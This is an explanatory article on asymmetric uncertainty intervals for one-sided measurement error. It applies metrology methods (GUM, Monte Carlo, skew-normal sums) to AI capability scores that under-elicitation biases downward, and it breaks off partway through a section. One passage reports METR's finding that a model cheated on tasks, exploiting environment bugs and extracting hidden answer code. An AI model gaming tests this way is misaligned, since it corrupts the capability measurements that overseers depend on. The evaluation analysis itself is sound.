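# Asymmetric coverage intervals for one-sided measurement error, with AI capability scores as the test case

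## Errors that can go only one way

A one-sided measurement error can push a result in only one direction. A tilted ruler always overstates the distance between two parallel lines, because a slanted path between them is longer than a perpendicular one. An AI system that works with weak prompts or poor tools tends to score below what it can do. Most methods for stating uncertainty assume that errors in either direction are about equally likely, and they report a result "plus or minus" some amount. When the error goes only one way, such an interval can reach too far on one side and not far enough on the other. An asymmetric interval extends further on the side where the true value may lie.

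The international reference for evaluating measurement uncertainty is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). Its current text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). In the GUM's standard procedure, the analyst expresses every source of uncertainty as a standard deviation and combines these into one figure. The final interval normally extends equally far above and below the estimate.

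Supplement 1 to the GUM (available in the International Organization of Legal Metrology's 2008 edition, *Evaluation of measurement data*) works with whole probability distributions. It uses the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and calculates the result each time, building up a distribution for the result. The supplement lists marked asymmetry among the conditions under which the standard procedure can give unrealistic intervals.

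### Basic terms

The *measurand* is the particular quantity that someone wants to measure. Its definition must be complete enough to give it a single value at the required accuracy. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. The definition of its length must include a temperature and a pressure if the length is needed to the nearest micrometre, since both change the length, but not if it is needed only to the nearest millimetre.

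The *error* of a result is the result minus the true value of the quantity being measured. Part of the error is random, so it varies between repetitions and averages out over many of them. The rest is *systematic error*, which is the mean of an infinite number of repetitions under the same conditions minus the true value. A *systematic effect* is a recognised influence that causes systematic error. For example, a voltmeter draws a little current from the circuit, which changes the voltage across the resistor under test.

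Nobody can know an error exactly, because that would require knowing the true value. Uncertainty measures how widely the plausible values of the measurand spread. *Standard uncertainty*, written u, is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. An analyst can evaluate it from the scatter of repeated observations, which the GUM calls a Type A evaluation, or from other information such as a manufacturer's specification or professional judgement, which is Type B. A Type B distribution describes what the analyst believes about a quantity, even though the quantity may have one fixed value.

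A *coverage interval* contains the value of the measurand with a stated probability, often 95%, given the available information. This probability is called the *coverage probability*. A *one-sided limit* is a single number that the measurand lies below, or above, with the stated probability. Metrologists avoid the term "confidence interval" here because it has a different meaning in statistics.

### The tilted height gauge

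JCGM works through a one-sided error in an annex of practical guidance. The instrument is a manometer, which shows pressure as the height of a column of liquid. Someone measures the vertical height h of the column with a gauge whose axis leans away from the vertical by a small angle β. The gauge gives a distance l along its own slanted axis, and h is the projection of that distance onto the vertical:

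h = l cos β

The cosine of any small nonzero angle is less than one, so l is larger than h whichever way the gauge leans, which is called the "cosine error".

To find the correction, the annex introduces δ = 1 − cos β, which turns the equation into h = l(1 − δ). For small angles in radians, δ is close to β²/2. Suppose the gauge can lean only within one vertical plane, and that a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ describes what the analyst knows about the angle. Left and right are then equally likely, but squaring removes the sign, and δ has the density

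p(δ) = exp(−δ/σ²) / (σ√(πδ)), for δ > 0

This density is highest at zero and falls from there, so zero is the most probable correction, but the mean is σ²/2 and the standard deviation is σ²/√2. If the gauge can lean in any direction, the density becomes exp(−δ/σ²)/σ². It is also highest at zero, and its mean and standard deviation are both σ².

For example, suppose σ is 0.05 radians, a little under three degrees, and the reading is 1,000 mm. If the tilt is confined to one plane, the mean correction is 1.25 mm, so the best estimate of the height is 998.75 mm, and the tilt contributes a standard uncertainty of about 1.8 mm. If the tilt can be in any direction, the mean correction and its standard uncertainty are both 2.5 mm, and the best estimate is 997.5 mm.

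The height estimate therefore depends on how uncertain the analyst is about the angle. Doubling σ quadruples the correction, although the most likely angle is still zero. With an ordinary symmetric error, more uncertainty widens the interval without changing the estimate.

The GUM's standard formula for combining uncertainties fails here because it uses the slope of the equation at the best estimate of each input, and the slope of cos β at β = 0 is zero. An analyst who applied the formula directly to β would find no correction and no uncertainty from the tilt. Working with δ avoids this problem.

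The same geometry can also produce readings that are always too short. If the measurand h′ is the slanted length and the gauge records only its projection, then l = h′ cos β, and the analyst adds the correction to get h′ ≈ l(1 + δ). This case more closely resembles a weak test of an AI, where the observed value falls short of the quantity of interest.

### Excess reagent in a titration

The other one-sided case in the annex comes from chemistry. In a titration, a chemist adds reagent to a solution until a signal marks the end point, then calculates the concentration of a substance in the solution from the amount added. That amount always exceeds what the signal required. The excess is unknown, but the calculation needs a value for it.

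JCGM tells the analyst to assume a suitable probability distribution for the excess and use that distribution's mean and variance. The annex gives two examples. The first, *uniform from zero*, gives equal density to every excess between zero and a stated maximum C₀, so its mean is C₀/2. For example, if a burette releases drops of 0.05 mL and the end point could fall anywhere within the last drop, the mean excess is 0.025 mL. The second is the *half-normal distribution*, the non-negative half of a normal distribution centred on zero. It makes small excesses more likely than large ones and sets no maximum. Its mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, where σ is the scale of the original normal distribution.

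Both distributions have a mean above zero, but only one makes an excess near zero especially likely. The annex does not establish which one a chemist should use.

### Under-elicitation in AI tests

In a typical capability test, an AI system attempts a set of tasks and the testers report the share it solves. That share depends on the system and on how the testers run it: the wording of the prompts, the tools available, the computing time, and any further training before the test. AI researchers call getting a system to perform at its best *elicitation*. *Under-elicitation* is testing that fails to draw out all the system can do.

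*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. The error has a direction because a poor test can miss a capability that a system has, but a system cannot show a capability it lacks, except through lucky guesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety testing: the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, so most risk evaluations are biased towards underestimation. Because this argument concerns worst-case harm rather than average scores, it supports the point about capability scores only by analogy and does not establish the size of any shortfall in a score.

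Some evidence suggests that the shortfall can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that on certain tasks that required a system to act over several steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. The finding is about older systems, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

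Developers know that evaluations can underestimate a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and tools in its in-depth evaluations to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers objected that the developer gave no empirical evidence that its efforts matched those of a determined attacker. Better elicitation should reduce the shortfall, but readers cannot tell from a list of techniques how much of it remains.

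### The measurement model

In the AI case the measurand, Y, is the score the system would reach if testers drew out its ability in full. As with the steel bar, the definition needs details. It has to fix which tools the system may use, how much computing time it gets and whether fine-tuning counts, or else there is no single value to measure. The *shortfall*, b, is the amount, zero or more, by which under-elicitation lowers the score. Chance adds noise in both directions:

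observed score = Y − b + noise

Let X stand for the score that this particular test set-up would give on average over many repetitions. The observed score is an estimate of X, with a standard uncertainty u that covers chance variation only. The measurand is then

Y = X + b, with b ≥ 0

This is close to the simplest case of the general form in Supplement 1, where the measurand is a function of several input quantities, each with its own distribution. It also makes precise a remark in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim which leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Such a claim is about X, but most readers will take it to be about Y.

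For a given system and set-up, the shortfall b has one value, which the testers do not know. A distribution for b therefore describes their knowledge of it. Repeating the test will neither reveal b nor reduce it. Four times as many tasks would halve u but leave b unchanged.

The model covers only one systematic effect. A system may also score too high, for example because the test tasks appeared in its training data. An analyst who suspected this would have to add another term with the opposite sign.

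### A running example

Suppose an AI system solves 107 of 267 tasks. That is 40.1%, or a score of 40 points after rounding. Suppose also that a score of 50 points or more would call for extra safeguards. If the 267 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard uncertainty of the score follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

u = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 267) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points

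An evaluator who ignores under-elicitation sets b to zero and treats X as if it were Y. For a normal distribution, the interval that extends 1.645 standard uncertainties on both sides of the estimate holds 90% of the probability. That leaves 5% above the upper end, so the same factor gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

40 + 1.645 × 3 = 44.9 points

The threshold is more than five points above this limit. On these assumptions, the probability that the measurand exceeds 50 is about 0.04%, so the evaluator would conclude that the system is safely below the threshold.

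That conclusion depends on assuming b = 0. A shortfall of 5.1 points, or about 14 of the 267 tasks, would bring the upper limit to the threshold. A shortfall of 10 points would put the best estimate itself at 50. The standard uncertainty of 3 points does not account for either possibility, since it measures only how much the score would vary by chance under the same set-up.

The lower limit, 40 − 4.9 = 35.1 points, remains valid however large the shortfall is. The shortfall is never negative, so adding it can only raise the measurand, and the probability that Y lies above 35.1 is at least 95%. Under-elicitation undermines only the upper limit, which is the one that matters for a decision about safeguards.

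### The correction that a one-sided distribution implies

JCGM expects analysts to correct a result for every significant systematic effect they recognise, and to include the uncertainty of the correction in the uncertainty of the result. Analysts should avoid enlarging the stated uncertainty instead of making a known correction, except in very special circumstances.

For the voltmeter, the correction comes from the electrical properties of the meter and the resistor. An AI evaluator may have only a belief that the score is too low by some unknown amount, but can still derive a correction by writing down a distribution for b. The mean of Y is the mean of X plus the mean of b. Because b is never negative and may be positive, its mean is above zero. If every shortfall between 0 and 10 points seems equally likely, the mean shortfall is 5 points and the best estimate of the measurand is 45, not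 40.

In principle, a correction is still needed if the error distribution peaks at zero, as the half-normal does. Supplement 1 uses the mean of the distribution as the estimate, not its most probable value, and the height gauge needed a correction even though the most likely tilt was zero. The GUM also advises that when an estimate lies closer to one bound than to the other, it may be appropriate to move it to the midpoint. For an observed score at the lower bound, this means adding half the maximum shortfall.

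OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), which covers building measurement models and is a later part of the same series, extends the principle to asymmetric random effects. Such effects often bias the measured value. Applying a correction with its own uncertainty is sometimes convenient, but the more general remedy is to fit a statistical model of how the data arose, using maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods.

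An evaluator who keeps 40 as the central value is therefore claiming that the shortfall is negligible, or that some other effect, such as prior exposure to the test tasks, raises the score by about as much.

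## Choosing a distribution for the shortfall

The size of the correction depends on the distribution that the evaluator writes down for b. Knowing only that b is never negative leaves a wide choice. In Supplement 1, JCGM describes the principle of maximum entropy as particularly useful for quantities that nobody has measured directly. The principle selects, from all the distributions g that agree with the available information, the one with the largest value of

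S[g] = −∫ g(ξ) ln g(ξ) dξ

This spreads the probability as widely as the information allows, so different information about b leads to a different distribution.

### Candidate distributions

The table gives four candidates. The 95% point is the value that b lies below with a probability of 95%.

| Distribution | Density for b ≥ 0 | Mean | Variance | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero, maximum a | 1/a up to a, then 0 | a/2 | a²/12 | 0.95a |
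| Exponential, mean m | exp(−b/m)/m | m | m² | 3.00m |
| Half-normal, scale σ | √(2/π) exp(−b²/2σ²)/σ | σ√(2/π) | σ²(1 − 2/π) | 1.96σ |
| Gamma, shape k, scale θ | b^(k−1) exp(−b/θ)/(Γ(k)θ^k) | kθ | kθ² | depends on k |

Supplement 1 assigns a uniform distribution when the analyst knows only a lower and an upper limit. For a shortfall the lower limit is zero, but the upper limit is harder to justify. Since no score can exceed 100 points, a system that scored 40 can't have a shortfall above 60. A uniform distribution from 0 to 60 would therefore cover every possible shortfall, but its mean of 30 would move the best estimate to 70 points. A smaller maximum is a strong claim, because it rules out every larger shortfall.

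The supplement uses the exponential distribution when the analyst knows only a best estimate of a non-negative quantity. Its density is highest at zero and has a long tail. Its standard deviation always equals its mean, so an evaluator who expects a shortfall of 5 points must also accept a 5% chance that the shortfall exceeds 15 points.

The GUM suggests the half-normal for the excess reagent in a titration, but the supplement does not include it among its standard assignments. The same principle of maximum entropy leads to it if the evaluator knows only the average of b². The resulting density is proportional to exp(−λb²), and σ is the root-mean-square shortfall. The density stays fairly flat near zero and then drops quickly. It is 61% of its peak at b = σ and about 1% at b = 3σ.

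All three of these treat a shortfall near zero as at least as likely as any other. A gamma distribution with k above 1 has a density of zero at b = 0 and a peak at (k − 1)θ. It would suit an evaluator who knows that the test set-up had a defect but not how much it lowered the score. Supplement 1 uses the gamma distribution for counted objects, such as particles in an air sample, so its shape is the only argument for using it here.

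JCGM leaves the final choice to the metrologist, who is responsible for the result and should record the reasons for it.

### The two distributions in the running example

The running example uses a half-normal distribution with σ = 6 points and a uniform distribution from 0 to 10 points. The half-normal has a mean of 4.8 points and a standard deviation of 3.6, while the uniform has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.9. The best estimates are therefore close, at 44.8 points with the half-normal and 45 with the uniform.

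The half-normal and uniform distributions differ more in the tail than near zero. The half-normal gives a 10% probability to shortfalls above 10 points, which the uniform rules out, and its 95% point is 11.8 points, compared with 9.5 for the uniform. The probability of a shortfall under 1 point is 13% for the half-normal and 10% for the uniform.

A gamma distribution with k = 3 and θ = 5/3 has the same mean and variance as the uniform, but it peaks at 3.3 points and gives a shortfall under 1 point a probability of only 2%. Its 95% point is 10.5, between those of the other two. The location of the peak therefore matters a good deal to an evaluator who wants to claim that under-elicitation is negligible, but much less to one who wants an upper limit, which depends more on the distribution's scale. Doubling the half-normal's σ from 6 to 12, for example, would raise its 95% point to 23.5.

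### How much elicitation changes scores

Evidence about the scale comes from studies that test the same model in different ways. Most vary the *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that runs a model through a task, gives it tools and controls what it sees at each step. The difference in score between weaker and stronger elicitation is usually called the *elicitation gap*. According to *Frontier Lag*, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research has observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation, and the UK AI Security Institute has described the same problem.

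*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second added separate planning and reviewing roles, and the third made the model write a complete plan before it started. The table shows how many percentage points the ReAct score and the worst of the three scores fell below the best.

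| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: worst | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The ReAct columns come closest to an evaluator who runs one standard set-up and stops. The average shortfall against the best scaffold was 5.2 points at Level 1 and 18.4 at Level 2. A half-normal fitted to the five values at each level has σ = 6.8 at Level 1 and 19.8 at Level 2. The running example's σ = 6 is therefore plausible for the easier tasks but much too small for the harder ones.

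These figures have three weaknesses. ReAct used somewhat different tools, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning in every run, so even the best scaffold's score may understate what a model could do. The table also leaves out attempts spoiled by a software fault that affected the Anthropic models. Counting them as wrong cuts the gap for Opus at Level 2 from 27.9 points to 14.0.

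Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. But Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap at Level 2. An evaluator therefore can't assume the shortfall shrinks as models improve.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a system has to fix. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The largest gap was 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine scaffolds. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the scaffolds, because the submissions date from 2023 to 2025 and teams put different amounts of effort into them. Even repeat submissions of the same scaffold with the same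 model differed by a median of 5.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also found that the better scaffold for one model could be the worse one for another. In one comparison, the difference between two scaffolds' scores changed by 15.1 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and reversed sign. A shortfall measured on one model therefore can't simply be used to correct the next model's score, even if the testers use the same software.

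Other studies report gaps of similar size. Starace cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on the same benchmark moves GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The gap can be smaller on purely question-and-answer tests. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

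Some of the largest figures provide little evidence about a typical test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 26.7 points, but this was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, and chance variation in a single trial was about 13 points. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a gain of 42.3 points for a weak model after a stronger model built its scaffold, but this was the best result from 72 runs. The gains also depended on how many correctable errors the weak model initially made, so a model with a high initial score had less to gain.

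Computing resources can affect scores even when the scaffold stays the same. Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, with the same harness and tasks. Success rates rose as the limits became looser, mainly because fewer runs crashed. A memory limit that is too tight is a simple source of one-sided error, since it can stop a run that would have succeeded.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

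In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

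ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. The model has to decide what to remember, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the measurand is defined. The Standard score is 37.2 points too low if the measurand is the score with the developer's own memory features, but that difference is not a measurement error if the measurand is the score under a common interface without them. Using the same harness for every model makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that any score reflects a model's full ability.

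OpenAI had earlier found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point in the same direction.

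ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how efficiently a system acts compared with people, not simply the share of tasks it solves. So a gap of 37 points on this scale doesn't translate into 37 points in the running example, but it shows that a shortfall can be far outside the range that is likely under σ = 6.

### Whether the peak is at zero

A distribution that peaks at zero may be compatible with large published gaps, because part of their size comes from how the studies calculate them. Each gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and chance pushes it above zero even if every scaffold is equally good. For GPT-5.5 at Level 1 of GAIA, Starace's published intervals imply that chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points, close to the observed gap of 3.8.

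The gap also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds. If scores vary normally between scaffolds, the expected gap between the best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations for two scaffolds and 3.0 for nine. Publication also biases reported gaps upward, since a test in which two scaffolds gave the same result would attract little attention.

Starace's ReAct results avoid some of these problems because ReAct was the default scaffold and the study reports every comparison. Of the ten shortfalls, five are below 6 points and five are between 13 and 28. A half-normal with a scale of about 15 fits them reasonably well, but so would a mixture of tests where the default works well and tests where it fails badly. Ten values can't establish the shape of the distribution, especially since they come from only five models.

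A small gap between two scaffolds' scores doesn't prove that the shortfall is small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. If one scaffold solves tasks 1 to 40 and another solves tasks 21 to 60, both score 40, although the model has solved 60 different tasks across the two. Some of the 20 extra successes may be luck, but comparing total scores would miss all of them.

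An evaluator's knowledge of the test can justify one shape over the other. A peak at zero is reasonable if the evaluator worked seriously on prompts and tools and the last few improvements added almost nothing. It is hard to defend if the test used a generic harness known to discard the model's reasoning. In that case, it is better to fix the harness and repeat the test. If that is impossible, a distribution that peaks above zero is more accurate.

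The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the distribution of shortfalls peaks at zero for AI tests in general. It shows more clearly that shortfalls can be much larger than the distributions in the running example predict. Under a half-normal with σ = 6, a shortfall at least as large as Opus's 27.9 points has a probability of about 3 in a million, and the uniform from 0 to 10 excludes all five of the larger ReAct shortfalls. Both distributions describe a test with fairly good elicitation.

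### Errors that raise the score

A one-sided distribution also assumes that nothing inflates the score, but prior exposure to the test tasks can. OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training, and that exposed models were more likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues checked whether leading systems did better on the same benchmark's older problems, which would suggest exposure, and detected no such effect. Their check is indirect, though, because a model could have seen the newer problems too.

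Faulty test items can lower a score by rejecting correct solutions or raise it by accepting poor ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The score is therefore too high as a measure of how often a system produces usable code. METR does not call this a fundamental limit on capability, because the systems, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

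Cheating can have a much larger effect. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half of the time. Its result depends on how it counts the cheating:

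| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a success credits it with a task it may not be able to do honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure can create a shortfall, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

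If c, zero or more, is the amount by which such errors raise the score, the measurement model becomes

Y = X + b − c

The mean correction is then the mean of b minus the mean of c. If b is uniform from 0 to 10 points and c is uniform from 0 to 4, the mean correction falls from 5 points to 3. The lower limit of 35.1 points from the original calculation is also no longer reliable, because the true value may now lie below X.

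If the evaluator treats b and c as independent and gives them the same distribution, b − c is distributed symmetrically around zero. With two half-normals of scale 6, its standard deviation is 5.1 points. An evaluator who is equally unsure about under-elicitation and inflated scores therefore has no reason to use an asymmetric interval. To justify one, the evaluator has to make c small, for example by using new, unpublished tasks and checking the transcripts for cheating. The running example assumes that the evaluators have done this.

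### Estimating the scale from a few past gaps

Suppose an evaluator has measured the shortfall in four earlier tests of comparable systems and found gaps of 3, 5, 8 and 9 points. For a half-normal, the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ is the root mean square of the gaps:

σ̂ = √((3² + 5² + 8² + 9²)/4) = √(179/4) ≈ 6.7 points

If σ were exactly 6.7, the 95% point for the next shortfall would be 1.96 × 6.7 ≈ 13.1 points. But four gaps are too few to estimate σ well. If the next gap comes from the same distribution as the first four, whatever that distribution is, it has a one in five chance of being larger than all of them.

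A Bayesian calculation includes the uncertainty about σ. It starts with a distribution for σ before the data, called a prior. A common choice for a scale is a prior density proportional to 1/σ, which favours no particular order of magnitude. Multiplying it by the half-normal densities of the four gaps gives a distribution for σ proportional to

σ⁻⁵ exp(−179/(2σ²))

The next step is to average the half-normal density of a new shortfall b over this distribution. The result is proportional to

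(1 + b²/179)^(−5/2)

This is a *half-t distribution* with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 6.7. It describes the absolute value of a variable that follows Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its 95% point is 2.776 × 6.69 ≈ 18.6 points, 5.5 more than before. The mean shortfall also rises from 5.3 to 6.7 points, so uncertainty about σ changes the best estimate as well as the upper limit.

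JCGM uses the same reasoning in Supplement 1 for repeated readings with an unknown mean and variance. The result is also a t-distribution, but with one fewer degree of freedom than there are readings, because estimating the mean uses one. Here the underlying normal distribution has a fixed mean of zero, so all four degrees of freedom remain.

More data would reduce the penalty quickly. With the same root mean square of 6.7, ten past gaps would give a 95% point of 14.9 points, and twenty would give 14.0. With only four gaps, the choice of prior matters a lot. A uniform prior on σ gives a half-t with 3 degrees of freedom and a 95% point of 24.6 points.

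The calculation also treats the measured gaps as exact, but each is the difference between two scores that vary by chance. If each score had an independent standard uncertainty of 3 points, noise would add about 2 × 3² = 18 to the average squared gap. Subtracting this from 44.75 lowers the estimate of σ to 5.2. Running both set-ups on the same tasks would usually reduce the noise. The evaluator should also keep comparisons in which the supposedly stronger set-up scored lower, because dropping them would make the typical shortfall look larger than it is.

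## Running the Monte Carlo calculation

Once the evaluator has chosen a distribution for the shortfall b, the calculation needs no further judgement about the AI system. The evaluator computes the distribution of Y = X + b, where X is normal with mean 40 and standard deviation 3, and b is half-normal or uniform.

The Monte Carlo method does this by drawing many random pairs of X and b and adding the two values in each pair. JCGM points out that there is no random physical process to simulate here. Each trial is one combination of values that could be true, not a repeat of the AI test.

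### The steps

Supplement 1 sets out the procedure in six steps. In the running example they are:

1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. In each trial, draw a value of X and, independently, a value of b.
3. Add the two values to get Y.
4. Sort the M values of Y from lowest to highest.
5. Take their mean as the best estimate and their standard deviation as its standard uncertainty.
6. Read the ends of the coverage interval from the sorted list.

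In pseudocode, with a million trials:

```
M = 1000000
for r = 1 to M:
    x = normal(40, 3)
    b = abs(normal(0, 6))      # half-normal
                               # uniform: b = 10 * random()
    y[r] = x + b
sort y
estimate    = mean(y)
uncertainty = standard_deviation(y)
low_2.5     = y[25000]
high_95     = y[950000]
high_97.5   = y[975000]
```

Here normal(m, s) draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and random() draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Taking the absolute value makes the normal draw half-normal. Without the absolute value, b would be a symmetric error and the estimate would stay at 40.

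In one million draws sorted from lowest to highest, the 25,000th and 975,000th values form a 95% interval because 2.5% of the draws lie beyond each end. The 950,000th value is a one-sided 95% upper limit.

The method works for any distribution that a computer can sample. For example, if the evaluator estimated the scale from four past gaps, only the line for b changes. It becomes 6.69 times the absolute value of a draw from a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

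### How many trials to run

JCGM advises making the number of trials, M, at least 10,000 times 1/(1 − p), where p is the coverage probability. For a 95% interval, that means at least 200,000 trials. A million trials will often give the length of a 95% interval correctly to one or two significant digits, and they take a few seconds at most for a model this simple.

The random error of the simulation shrinks with the square root of M. For the mean, its standard deviation is 4.7/√M in the half-normal case. For the value below which a share q of the draws lie, it is approximately

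√(q(1 − q)/M) / g

where g is the density of Y at that value. The density is low in the tails, so the ends of an interval need more trials than the mean does. With 10,000 trials, the standard deviation of the simulated mean is 0.05 points, but that of the 95% upper limit is 0.13. With a million trials, the figures are 0.005 and 0.013.

No fixed number is certain to be enough for every problem, so Supplement 1 also has an adaptive procedure that runs the trials in batches. For a 95% interval, each batch has 10,000 trials. The procedure works as follows:

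1. Decide how many significant digits of the standard uncertainty matter. The tolerance is half a unit in the last of these digits. For a standard uncertainty of 4.7 it is 0.05 points.
2. After each batch, record its mean, its standard deviation and the two ends of its interval.
3. From the second batch onwards, average each of these four results over all the batches so far, and estimate the standard deviation of each average from the spread between batches.
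4. Stop when twice that standard deviation is within the tolerance for all four results. Then pool all the trials and calculate the final figures from them.

In the half-normal case, the upper end of the interval is the last result to stabilize. Its estimate from a batch of 10,000 trials has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, so the procedure would typically need about 40 batches, or 400,000 trials. If one significant digit is sufficient, the standard uncertainty rounds to 5, the tolerance is 0.5, and two batches are usually enough. The stopping point is random, and JCGM warns that the procedure can't guarantee the required accuracy.

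More trials reduce only the computational error, not the chance variation in the test score or the uncertainty about the shortfall.

### Exact answer for the half-normal shortfall

The running example can be solved without simulation, so it is a good test of the code. Economists have used the same sum since 1977, when Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt proposed it for studying inefficient firms. Chance can raise or lower a firm's output, but inefficiency can only lower it.

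To find the density of Y at a value y, multiply the density of each possible shortfall b by the density of X at y − b, and add up over all b ≥ 0. Write e for y − 40. The exponents of the two densities combine by completing the square, as *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) shows for the economists' model:

(e − b)²/(2u²) + b²/(2σ²) = e²/(2ω²) + (b − eσ²/ω²)²/(2τ²)

where ω² = u² + σ² and τ² = u²σ²/ω². Only the last term contains b, and it has the form of a normal distribution. Integrating over b ≥ 0 therefore gives a normal distribution function, and the density of Y is

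g(y) = (2/ω) φ(e/ω) Φ(αe/ω), with α = σ/u

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its distribution function. This is a *skew-normal distribution* with location 40, scale ω and shape α. In the running example, ω = √(3² + 6²) = 6.71 and α = 6/3 = 2. A shape of zero gives an ordinary normal distribution, and a positive shape gives a longer tail on the right.

Azzalini (2026), in *One-day course on symmetry-modulated distributions*, builds the same distribution from two independent standard normal variables, U₀ and U₁:

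Z = √(1 − δ²) U₀ + δ|U₁|

Setting δ = σ/ω and multiplying by ω turns the right-hand side into uU₀ + σ|U₁|, which is the chance error plus the half-normal shortfall.

Azzalini warns that the location of a skew-normal distribution is not its mean and the scale is not its standard deviation. The formulas for these, which Azzalini and Capitanio (1999), in *Statistical applications of the multivariate skew-normal distribution*, give in a more general form, are

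mean = 40 + ωδ√(2/π) = 44.8

standard deviation = ω√(1 − 2δ²/π) = 4.70

The upper limit is also easy to check by hand. Far above 40, the factor Φ(αe/ω) is almost 1, so the density is almost exactly twice that of a normal distribution with scale ω. The point with 5% of the skewed distribution above it therefore has 2.5% of the normal distribution above it, which puts the upper limit at 40 + 1.96 × 6.71 = 53.1 points.

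Statistical software can supply the other values. Azzalini notes that other authors have used the name "skew-normal" for different distributions since 1985, so the evaluator should compare the software's density with the formula above. Random draws from a package may be a weak check on the simulation. According to *dsn function*, the documentation of the R package sn, the package generates draws using the same additive form, so they would only repeat the simulation. The package's density function is a more independent test.

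### Exact answer for the uniform shortfall

If b is uniform from 0 to 10, the density of Y is the average of the normal density of X over all the shortfalls in that range:

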